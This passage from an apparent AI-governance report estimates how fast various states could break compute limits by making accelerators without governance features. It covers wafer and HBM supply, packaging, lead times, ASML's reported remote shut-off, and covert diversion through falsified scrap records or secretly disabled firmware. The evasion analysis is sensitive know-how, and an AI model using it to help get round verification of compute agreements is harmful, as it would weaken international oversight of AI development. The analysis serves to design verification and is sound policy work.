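Breaking the lower limits would take very few wafers. Half a wafer would supply the 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. Ten wafers would supply enough chips for a 10²⁴ FLOP run, four lots would supply enough for 10²⁵, and about 9,400 wafers would supply enough for 10²⁷. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced about 640,000 wafers at 5 nm-class nodes in the last quarter of 2025, or about 213,000 a month, so the chips for a 10²⁷ run would take less than 5 per cent of one month's output.

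Wafers are also cheap by the standards of a national programme. At Epoch AI's figure of about $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, the wafers for 320,000 H100s would cost about $165 million. A state in a hurry might risk that money by starting volume production before it had finished testing a revised design. Testing each wafer would reveal many faults before the state used any HBM. If the design worked, the state would have chips in volume soon after its engineers finished bring-up, instead of having to start another five-month production cycle.

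### Memory and packaging as limits

A state with plenty of wafers can still be short of finished accelerators, because each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At 60 per cent yield, 10,000 wafers a month produce 378,000 good H100 dies. Each die needs five HBM stacks, for a total of about 1.9 million stacks a month.

The same geometry gives an estimate of the packaging capacity needed. In CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, the die and its memory sit on a slice of silicon cut from another 300 mm wafer. An H100 package holds one die and six memory stacks, one of them a dummy. Epoch AI uses 11 by 11 mm for each stack, so the slice must cover at least 1,540 mm², and about 29 slices fit on a wafer. To package its 378,000 dies, the state would need about 13,000 of these wafers a month, a fifth of TSMC's capacity of roughly 66,000 at the end of 2025. Making the dies would take less than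 a twentieth of the world's 5 nm wafers.

The same imbalance limited the whole industry in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. Packaging has since become easier to get. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, the four companies' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99 per cent in early 2025 to 84 per cent at the end of the year, while their share of HBM rose to 97 per cent. The bottleneck can also move within a single company's supply chain. SemiAnalysis forecast that logic wafers would stop being the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend accelerators as its supplier expanded.

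If the state with 10,000 wafers a month can obtain only 100,000 HBM stacks a month, it can start only 20,000 packages a month. Some of those packages will fail, and their memory normally can't be reused, so the state ends up with about 18,000 working accelerators a month. Its output falls by about 95 per cent, and more logic wafers would not raise it.

The state could redesign the package to use three stacks instead of five and make about 30,000 accelerators a month. They would have the same peak speed but hold less data and spend more time waiting for it, so q would fall, offsetting part of the gain from making more accelerators.

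A better solution is for a state to stockpile HBM before the agreement limits sales. Epoch AI cites an estimate that Samsung exported about seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US controls took effect. At five stacks per package, that would be enough for more than a million accelerators, although Epoch AI assumes that most of the stacks were of an older, slower type.

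### When lead time matters more than output

The table below shows how long a state that reuses old masks would take to make enough chips. It assumes a six-month lead time, 34 accelerators per wafer and chips equal to an H100.

| Monthly production | 10²⁴ FLOP (320 chips) | 10²⁵ FLOP (3,200 chips) | 10²⁷ FLOP (320,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wafers, 3,400 chips | 6.1 months | 6.9 months | 100 months |
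| 1,000 wafers, 34,000 chips | 6.0 months | 6.1 months | 15 months |
| 10,000 wafers, 340,000 chips | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.9 months |
| 10,000 wafers, HBM for 18,000 chips | 6.0 months | 6.2 months | 24 months |

At the two lower limits, lead time accounts for nearly all the breakout time. Increasing production a hundredfold saves less than a month. An HBM shortage also makes little difference, because a 10²⁵ run needs only about 18,000 stacks and a 10²⁴ run needs 1,800. To delay a state at these limits, other parties would have to lengthen the lead time, for instance by ensuring that no usable masks without the feature remained.

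At 10²⁷ FLOP, output matters much more. The memory shortage in the last row adds 17 months for a state that would otherwise finish within a month of its first chip. Weak chips have a similar effect. If q were 0.4, a state making 34,000 chips a month would need 24 months of production instead of nine. The two parts of breakout time are equal when N = L × q × r, which is about 20,000 H100-equivalents for a state making 3,400 a month with a six-month lead.

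A state that has to design a new accelerator would need about 39 months to prepare for a 10²⁷ run, assuming a lead time of 30 months and production of 34,000 chips a month. Extra memory or packaging capacity would help it very little, because more than three-quarters of that time would pass before the first chip appeared.

The 100 months in the top row is misleading in one respect. It assumes that the state saves up 320,000 chips and only then begins a 90-day run. A slow producer would do better to put each chip to work as it arrived. Its total computation would then grow with the square of time, and it would reach a training limit of C after

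t = √(2C ÷ (u × q × r)) months,

where u is the useful work that one H100 does in a month, about 10²¹ FLOP. At 3,400 chips a month, the state would complete 10²⁷ FLOP about 24 months after its first chip. Saving up the chips first would take 94 months, plus three for the run. In the HBM example, the time from first chip to finished run would fall from about 21 months to ten.

These are best cases, because adding chips to a run in progress is awkward and some chips would fail before the run ended. The state would also need a data centre to house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that every 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW, so 320,000 would need about 320 MW. The state could build the data centre during the lead time, but would have to start well before it knew whether the chips worked.

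Aarne and Petrie observe that a state with its own chip production could leave an agreement gradually by going back to chips without the feature, which would give others a chance to react. This holds for a state working towards 10²⁷ FLOP with limited memory, since each month of production adds only a little to its total. But if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the first lot of chips is more than enough to exceed it, so other states would have to notice the violation while the wafers were still in the fab or during the three months of training that followed.

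## States with leading-edge fabrication

Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have working leading-edge fabs, and Japan is trying to join them. The three states with working fabs could break an agreement without first building a fab or training a workforce, so their lead time could be close to the five or six months that production takes. But each still imports something it needs to make chips, and most of the fabs belong to companies with foreign customers.

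### What each state has at home

The table shows the position in late 2026.

| State | Leading-edge logic | HBM | Advanced packaging | Accelerator design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, the largest producer | Some, from Micron's plants | TSMC, with nearly all CoWoS capacity | Contract design firms |
| South Korea | Samsung | Samsung and SK Hynix, the largest producers | Samsung, on a smaller scale | Small firms such as Rebellions |
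| United States | TSMC and Intel | None in volume | Intel; Amkor from 2028 | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others |
| Japan | Rapidus, not yet in volume production | Micron makes memory dies but stacks them mainly in Taiwan | Pilot line | Few teams |

Taiwan could start fastest. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so most of the world's accelerator masks are in its fabs. TSMC could reuse an old mask set immediately, and firmware that Nvidia signed for the original chips should run on the new copies.

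Taiwan's weak point is memory, most of which comes from South Korea. A run of 320,000 H100s would need about 1.8 million HBM stacks, allowing for failed packages. But the memory for most of the world's accelerators passes through Taiwan for packaging. If TSMC used all its packaging capacity for H100s, it would need nearly ten million stacks a month. Actual use is lower, but a few weeks' stock could still supply the whole run.

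South Korea is the only one of the four with every step from design to packaging in place. Rebellions, a South Korean company, has designed an accelerator that Samsung fabricates and packages with HBM. Production at scale would be difficult because Samsung makes far fewer advanced logic chips than TSMC. Samsung also can't use Nvidia's H100 masks, so engineers would have to lay out the design again for Samsung's process.

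In the United States, the main problem is packaging. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips and already contributes to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC planned to start moving equipment into a second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into a third in September 2027. *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (The Korea Times, 2026) put the company's total American investment pledge at $265 billion and listed Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom among the Arizona site's customers.

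In June 2026, many chips made in Arizona still had to go to Asia for advanced packaging, TrendForce reported. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators combine two large dies with eight HBM stacks, and in late 2025 all the CoWoS packaging plants that could join them were in Taiwan, according to I-Connect007. TSMC plans to open its own advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, should start packaging in Peoria, Arizona, in early 2028, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC-Amkor Deal Connects More of Arizona’s Chip Supply Chain*. Nvidia is paying Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in the state (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). Amkor expects to finish a second phase, nearly twice the size of the first, by the end of 2029.

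Until 2028, the United States cannot package top-end Nvidia accelerators in volume by the usual method, CoWoS. Wccftech's *Nvidia first Arizona made Blackwell wafer exposes a hidden weakness* names Intel's EMIB as an alternative to CoWoS. EMIB connects neighbouring dies through small pieces of silicon set into the package, and Intel runs it in New Mexico. Engineers would have to redesign a CoWoS package for EMIB, and perhaps also the contacts on the die. A state that needed chips quickly could also choose ones that don't require CoWoS. Nvidia already sells such chips, but they are slower and harder to combine for large training runs.

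The United States would also have to import its HBM. Micron is an American company, but it makes its HBM in Asia.

Japan is furthest behind. Rapidus, which is developing a 2 nm process with IBM, made its first prototype transistors in 2025 and planned volume production for 2027. No accelerator has a proven mask set for Rapidus's process, so Japan would probably need a new design. Japan is stronger in supplies, since its companies make most of the world's EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries the pattern onto the wafer.

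### How long each state would need

The estimates below are based on the lead times for old masks, revised designs and new accelerators. They assume that each chip is equivalent to one H100 and that enough HBM is in stock or still arriving, except at the slow end of Taiwan's range. Companies do not publish capacity in enough detail, so the production rates are assumptions about what a government could divert or commandeer.

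| State | Route | Assumed chips per month | First chips | 320,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Old masks | 18,000–340,000 | 5–6 months | 6–24 months |
| South Korea | Old or revised domestic design | 20,000–85,000 | 5–13 months | 9–29 months |
| United States | Current design, repackaged with EMIB | 10,000–50,000 | 8–13 months | 14–45 months |
| Japan | New design | 17,000–85,000 | 18–46 months or more | 22–65 months or more |

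In every row, the state would have 3,200 H100-equivalents within about ten days of its first volume output.

Taiwan's range at 320,000 is wide because it depends on how much HBM the state can get. Using Blackwell chips instead of H100s would reduce the HBM needed for the run from 1.8 million stacks to about 1.3 million, because each Blackwell chip has more stacks than an H100 (eight) but more than twice the 16-bit speed.

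Taiwan could move much faster if the governance feature were on a separate processor. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the four largest accelerator designers used about 25,000 advanced wafers a month. Each wafer spends three or four months in the fab, so about 75,000 to 100,000 accelerator wafers are part-finished at any time, nearly all of them in Taiwan. About 9,400 would be enough for 320,000 H100s. A government that seized the wafers and the dies already in packaging could have its first ungoverned accelerators within weeks and all 320,000 within about three months. This would not work if the feature were built into those dies and already active.

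### Hosting a fab without controlling it

A government does not automatically control a fab on its territory. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Laws have let presidents order companies to put government contracts first, but these orders bind only people and companies within reach of American law. If the US government commandeered TSMC's Arizona fab, the parent company in Taiwan could recall its engineers and stop providing technical support.

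The Chinese memory company Fujian Jinhua lost foreign help after the United States banned exports to it in October 2018. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC had sent it about 300 engineers, and more than 200 of them went home after the ban, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

South Korea would need the least foreign cooperation to make AI chips without governance features. Samsung can make the logic and memory and package them together, and its headquarters and most advanced fabs are in the country. Taiwan's government would also be dealing with a domestic company, TSMC, but TSMC's biggest customers are American, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

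The United States has a different advantage because it hosts the chip designers. For example, Nvidia could order accelerators from TSMC as usual and then, under a secret government order, supply firmware that leaves the governance feature inactive. TSMC and its packaging staff might never learn of the violation, so the United States would need neither domestic packaging nor the cooperation of foreign engineers. This works only if the feature depends on firmware or keys that an American company controls.

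### Open seizure and quiet diversion

A government that openly seizes a production line can use its full output, but outsiders will know within days because customers will miss their deliveries and foreign engineers will report what has happened. Suppliers can then stop shipments. The plan makes sense only if the government can finish before other countries respond effectively, or if it doesn't care how they respond.

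If a state secretly diverts a few wafers, its suppliers keep working with it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes between under-reporting output, using undeclared machines at a declared fab, and building a secret fab. Under-reporting would be easiest for a state that already hosts leading-edge fabs, since it requires no new machines.

If Taiwan diverted just 1 per cent of those 25,000 accelerator wafers a month, it would get 250 wafers, or about 8,500 H100s, each month. At that rate, it would have 3,200 chips in less than two weeks, but 320,000 would take more than three years. Managers could record the four lots of wafers needed for 3,200 chips as scrap, but the 376 lots needed for 320,000 would be much harder to explain.

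The extra work on the lithography machines would also be hard to notice. In 2018 ASML estimated that one EUV machine could print one layer on 45,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply*. TSMC's 5 nm-class process can use up to 14 EUV layers, so four lots would need at most

100 wafers × 14 layers ÷ 45,000 ≈ 0.03 machine-months,

or about 23 hours on one machine. Newer models are faster. For comparison, EUV machines are out of service for 15 to 20 per cent of the time even with full support, according to The Dutch Investors, in *Inside ASML*.

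People are a bigger risk than machine records. Most technicians handle numbered lots and need not know what is on them, but someone has to take the old masks out of storage, schedule the lots, falsify the scrap records and find HBM and packaging slots. A few dozen people might be enough for one batch. A programme lasting years would involve many more, including staff who regularly deal with Nvidia or with foreign memory suppliers.

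### Can ASML switch the machines off?

In May 2024, people familiar with the matter told reporters that ASML could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines. According to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, they said ASML had reassured the Dutch government of this when the government asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. The reported shut-off is part of the remote access that ASML uses for servicing and updates. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the public evidence consists of anonymous accounts, which concern only EUV machines.

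The accounts leave out whether ASML's machines stop only on command or also after too long without contact, and nobody outside the companies seems to know. If they stop only on command, a government could disconnect them before ASML had any reason to act. Disconnecting them would only delay the shutdown if they also stop after losing contact, which is why Petrie's off-switch for accelerators uses expiring permission.

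Disconnecting an EUV machine would probably alert ASML. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that, according to an internal ASML presentation, 314 EUV machines are in operation worldwide, all in continuous contact with the company. ASML can detect interruptions and unusual activity. The presentation also says that customers cannot dismantle, move and reinstall a machine without ASML's help, which makes it difficult to equip a secret fab with machines from a known one.

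That gives ASML a good chance of noticing an open seizure but a much smaller chance of noticing quiet diversion. ASML says it has no access to customers' proprietary data, so a machine printing an old design during an ordinary shift should look normal to the company.

The decision to switch off a fab would also be political. The Dutch government might disable fabs in Taiwan that an invader had seized, but disabling American fabs would be riskier, particularly because ASML develops and builds its EUV light sources in San Diego and the United States could retaliate by cutting off that supply.

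### How long a line could run after a cut-off

Even without a remote shut-off, EUV machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance. People quoted in the Bangkok Post said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's parts, and ASML says they need constant servicing (DutchNews.nl, 2026). ASML has a commercial interest in sounding indispensable, and in June 2026 it was also trying to convince Washington that nobody could be secretly running one of its machines in China.

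A fab would still have some supplies at first. ASML's *Customer support* says the company stores spare parts close to its customers' machines. TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers for ASML's EUV light sources, also keeps parts on site and has trained ASML employees to do more than 95 per cent of the service work on its equipment. Some of these employees live near the fab and might keep working for a government that paid or compelled them. TSMC may need them less than other customers, because ASML offers contracts under which chipmakers do some routine maintenance.

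The debate over equipment in China gives a rough upper estimate of how long chipmaking machines could run without servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the most advanced foreign machines there to stop within a year if servicing ends. The article is more doubtful, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and would stay, and unofficial suppliers could copy some of the parts. EUV parts would be much harder to copy than parts for the older machines used in China.

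Fujian Jinhua is the closest real example. Staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the US export ban and ASML's left within days, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Jinhua's pilot line produced 5,000 usable wafers a month. Silicon UK later reported that production would halt by March, about five months after the ban, because imported materials were running out. Jinhua made memory without EUV, so its machines were simpler than TSMC's, but it was a new company with smaller stocks and less experience.

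This evidence supports only a wide estimate of how long a leading-edge line could keep running, from a few weeks to about a year, with output falling throughout. New EUV machines would not arrive in time to help. ASML has been cutting the time it takes to build one from 22 weeks to 15 or 16, but it is almost fully booked for 2027, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

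Losing access to design software matters less after tape-out. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and the US government could tell them to stop renewing another state's licences. This would badly delay a new accelerator in South Korea or Japan but would not affect a fab reusing old masks.

### One breakout from existing stocks

No state has a full domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, as Aarne and Petrie note, so none could keep making them indefinitely if everyone else stopped trading with it. But breakout requires only enough working machines, parts and materials for one large batch.

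Printing 14 EUV layers on the 9,400 wafers needed for 320,000 H100s would take one EUV machine about three months. TSMC has many more of these machines than it would need, so it could take parts from most of them to keep a few running for the three or four months that the wafers spend in the fab. But the rest of the production line would also have to keep running that long, and a shortage of one gas or one type of etching part could stop it.

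Taiwan could plausibly do this with what is normally in its fabs and warehouses. South Korea would have plenty of HBM, but a cut-off could disrupt its memory and logic production together, because Samsung and SK Hynix also use EUV for memory, as EMSNow's *Fire at ASML’s Berlin Plant May Impact EUV Optical Component Supply* reported. The United States would first have to import well over a million HBM stacks and expand its packaging lines, and other countries might ask why it was doing so.

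The notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It recommend stricter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment than on sales of chips, because a country could join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. Its fabs could then go on producing accelerators for years. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could divide the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. An agreement would also have to limit stocks of HBM, spare parts and old masks, or a state could stockpile what it needed from the others before breaking the rules.

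## States with older or equipment-limited fabrication

China makes AI accelerators in large numbers without EUV lithography, and no foreign government decides what goes into them. Huawei designs most of them, under the name Ascend, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) now makes most of the new silicon. An American rule such as the Chip Security Act could require location checks on Nvidia chips in China, but not on Ascend chips.

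Foreign chips are also becoming rarer in China. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive put his company's share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Taiwan or the United States would have to remove a governance feature to break an agreement, but China's own chips have never been under a foreign requirement to include one. The main question is therefore whether an agreement could get a common feature into the chips that Chinese fabs already make.

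### How good SMIC's process is

SMIC's newest process, N+3, is best described as a dense 7 nm-class node, though before anyone had taken a chip apart, observers' guesses also included 5 nm and 6 nm. Two laboratories have since examined the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed the process as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm technology, with significantly larger features than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that it packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. By Epoch AI's figures, N+3 fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

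SMIC gets this density from DUV machines by multiplying the lines they print. Ahmad and Wagner infer from their cross-sections that the machine prints a pattern that repeats every 128 nm. The fab then coats the sides of each line with another material and removes the original line, which leaves two in its place. Doing this twice reduces the repeat distance to about 32 nm. Every doubling adds deposition and etching steps, and errors in the first lines carry over into the final ones.

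Those errors matter most for large dies. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, March 2026) predicted that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre accelerators because too few of the chips would work. But Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI report that SMIC uses N+3 for Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950.

Huawei seems to have dealt with the problem by making the dies smaller. A common approximation for yield is

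Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70 per cent. With the same density of defects, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12 per cent. Huawei's previous accelerator, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm², many of which came from TSMC. The 950 has two of about 400 mm². On the same assumption, the change would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent.

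About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, so a 35 per cent yield gives 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips with two dies each. If packaging ruins a fifth of those chips, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, 20 remain. Each does about half the work of an H100, so a wafer gives about 10 H100-equivalents, compared with 34 for an experienced manufacturer making H100s. SMIC does not publish its yields. TMTPost's column *华为43%，寒武11%* put them just above 50 per cent in 2025 but cites no source. That yield would mean about 29 chips per wafer after the same packaging losses.

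### Huawei's output in 2026

The Wall Street Journal's sources expect Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and to make about 750,000 of the Ascend 950, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*. Tom's Hardware applies the 750,000 figure only to the 950PR, one of the 950's two versions. Epoch AI also reaches 1.5 million by estimating how many chips each source of memory could support.

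| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before export controls | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The two totals match, but Epoch AI's would include 1.07 million 950s instead of 750,000. The match is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI took its 950PR figure from the press. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported an earlier plan for Huawei to distribute 1.6 million dies in 2026, across two types of chip. This figure isn't directly comparable to the two totals because it counts dies instead of accelerators. Huawei planned 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies each. If the other 1.2 million dies went into two-die chips, the total would be only about 700,000 accelerators.

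Epoch AI converts its figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents. It counts each 950 as half an H100 because the chip does about half as many 8-bit operations per second. The first 950PRs may be slower than that. Epoch AI uses Huawei's announced 4-bit speed of 2 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations), but CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026) reported 1.56 petaFLOP per second for the product at launch. If the 8-bit speed is lower by the same proportion, Huawei's total for the year falls to about 800,000 H100-equivalents.

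Nvidia is far ahead of Huawei in both chip performance and total computing power produced. World Journal puts Nvidia's best chip at about four times the performance of Huawei's best, and Epoch AI puts it at 6.75 times in 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated about 4 per cent even after assuming that Huawei would make two million chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, was more positive, telling investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind and that the sole problem is production capacity. These comparisons matter if an agreement is meant to preserve a balance between two powers, but for a fixed limit on training, the number of chips China has matters regardless of how many Nvidia makes.

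Peak speed also makes the Ascend chips look better than they are. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' prompts, a stage of running a model that needs relatively little memory bandwidth. The chips are less proven for training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. In September 2026, Inc. Russia reported that leading Chinese developers were still training on Nvidia chips and using domestic ones mainly to run finished models.

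That may soon change, because DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT, the version with faster memory, in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. By their specifications, these chips equal about 80,000 H100s, which could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Some of the proposed treaties would ban training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, a twenty-fifth of that amount, or require a licence for them.

### Memory, wafers and machines

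Analysts disagree about what limits Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI blames the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to the supply of wafers from SMIC. Published wafer counts also conflict. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gave the lowest count, which the table compares with two others.

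| Source | Advanced wafers a month | Plan or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, through Reuters | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 in one to two years, and 500,000 more by 2030 |
| The Wall Street Journal, through World Journal | About 30,000 in 2025 | Over 500,000 by 2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 |

The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis counts SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, while the other two cover several Chinese companies and define the node cutoff less precisely. A fair range for the start of 2026 is 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month.

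Even the low end is more than Huawei needs for its accelerators. At 20 chips per wafer, 750,000 to 1.07 million Ascend 950s take 3,000 to 4,500 wafers a month. Phone chips account for much of the rest. At Epoch AI's example yield, every ten million of them would take another 2,600 wafers a month for a year. The government could reassign those wafers to accelerators in an emergency, but the extra wafers would be little use without memory. Epoch AI's explanation is therefore more convincing for Huawei, though a smaller company with lower priority at SMIC could still be short of wafers.

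The memory shortage should ease. In late 2024 Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out during 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was putting 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecasts quoted by Epoch AI show this rising to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could then make just under a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone. Foreign governments would have strong leverage over Huawei's output in 2027 but much less a year or two later.

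The wafer targets for 2030 deserve more scepticism. Half a million wafers a month would be more than twice the world's output at 5 nm-class nodes in late 2025. SMIC would need a huge number of DUV machines, which the Match Act is meant to make harder to buy and service.

A Chinese EUV machine would help, since it would replace much of the repeated patterning with single exposures. A Reuters investigation in December 2025 described a prototype in Shenzhen that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines until after 2030. Analysts cited by World Journal think matching today's EUV technology will take at least ten years, and the most pessimistic say 50. Getting from a prototype that prints a few chips to machines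 that run all day in a fab takes a long time, so EUV probably matters little to an agreement made in the next few years, though one meant to last into the late 2030s would have to account for it.

### Bringing Chinese chips under a common design

Huawei, Cambricon and the internet companies could adopt a common feature without making the same chip, by each adding the same audited module to their own accelerators. The module could be small. Petrie's 10,000 security blocks need 400 million transistors, which would occupy about 3.5 mm² at N+3's density, less than 1 per cent of one Ascend 950 die.

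SMIC would be the natural place to check for the module, since most of the designers depend on it. The agreement could forbid SMIC from accepting an accelerator's masks unless they included the approved circuit. But the number of fabs that would need checking is growing. Nikkei reported that Hua Hong and several companies linked to Huawei are expanding into advanced chips or planning to. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants whose ownership is unclear. According to World Journal, Beijing is encouraging chip companies to license technology to one another, so more fabs may learn to make accelerators at 7 nm.

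An agreement to add governance features could also take years to affect Huawei's chips. Huawei releases a new Ascend chip every year. In September 2026 it moved the Ascend 960 up to the first quarter of 2027, with the 970 to follow in 2028 and the 980 in 2029 (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). SMIC must already be making the 960. If a secure new chip takes at least two years to develop, as Scher and Thiergart expect, an agreement signed at the end of 2026 could change the 980 and perhaps late versions of the 970. In the meantime, at the 2026 rate, Huawei would make another 1.8 million H100-equivalents without the feature.

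China also has a large stock of chips already. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes", racks of chips linked into one system. If each has the standard 384 chips, they add up to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run if someone could gather them in one place. A shared design for new chips would therefore achieve little unless the parties also registered the old ones and retrofitted as many as possible.

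China is very unlikely to accept a module designed in the United States. Officials have privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and a vice-premier reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. A jointly designed module that also went into Nvidia's chips might have a better chance. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so China would accept checks on its own output in return for checks on Nvidia's, which would be 26 times as large. The counterargument is that China is short of chips and would resist anything that slowed its fabs, even briefly.

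### How quickly China could go back

Suppose the feature is built into the die of all new Ascend chips, and China then returns to masks it kept from before the agreement. According to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, SMIC takes about eight months from starting a wafer to finishing a packaged Ascend processor. The estimate for similar TSMC nodes is three months, which is less than the five or six months assumed above for Taiwan. If JP Morgan's analysts left out some steps, the eight-month estimate is also too short.

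The table divides Epoch AI's annual estimates by twelve and assumes that China can switch all of its production at once.

| Memory available | H100-equivalents a month | Production time for 320,000 | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, 2026 | 73,000 | 4.4 months | 12 months |
| All Chinese-made memory, 2026 | 42,000 | 7.7 months | 16 months |
| Chinese HBM only, 2026 | 10,000 | 32 months | 40 months |
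| Chinese HBM only, 2028 | 80,000 | 4 months | 12 months |

The second row relies heavily on the 950PR, a poor training chip, so the true figure for a training run is probably between the second and third rows. The differences hardly matter for 3,200 H100-equivalents, because even with only Chinese HBM, production takes ten days once the first chips appear, and breakout takes a little over eight months.

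A separate guarantee processor would greatly shorten these times, because China, like Taiwan, could use its part-finished chips. SMIC's long production time would leave more of these chips available, since eight months of production at the 2026 rate comes to nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents. The first chips could be ready within weeks if China had enough memory for them, which could include smuggled HBM hidden until needed.

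### An AI chip at 28 nm

A state can make chips at older nodes without smuggling in lithography machines or splitting each layer over many exposures. Fabs have made 28 nm chips since about 2011, and these are widely used in cars, routers and televisions. Some accelerators were also made at 28 nm, including Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in use from 2015, and Nvidia's Tesla M40, a data-centre graphics chip released the same year.

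Google reports that the TPU peaks at 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. An H100 does 1,979 trillion, so matching one takes about 21.5 TPUs. But the TPU handles only whole numbers and was built to run finished models. Training adjusts a model in tiny steps, and rounding to 8-bit whole numbers would lose most of those steps.

Many researchers trained models on the M40. It does 6.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second and runs no faster with 16-bit numbers, so matching one H100 takes 145 M40s. A state starting today would do better, because most of the M40's area is used for flexible circuits that AI training does not need. The TPU is instead built around one large grid of multipliers. It multiplies 16-bit numbers at a quarter of its 8-bit speed, or 23 trillion a second. That is a rough guide to what a purpose-built 28 nm training chip of the same size and power could do, and 43 such chips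 would equal an H100.

The table shows what it takes to match 3,200 H100s, enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days. It assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre for the 28 nm chips, which is reasonable for a mature line, and ignores packaging losses.

| | H100 | First TPU, 8-bit | Hypothetical 16-bit training chip | Tesla M40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,200 | 69,000 | 138,000 | 465,000 |
| Good chips per wafer | 34 | 127 | 127 | 50 |
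| Wafers | 94 | 540 | 1,080 | 9,300 |
| Power for the chips alone | 2.2 MW | 5 MW | 10 MW | 116 MW |

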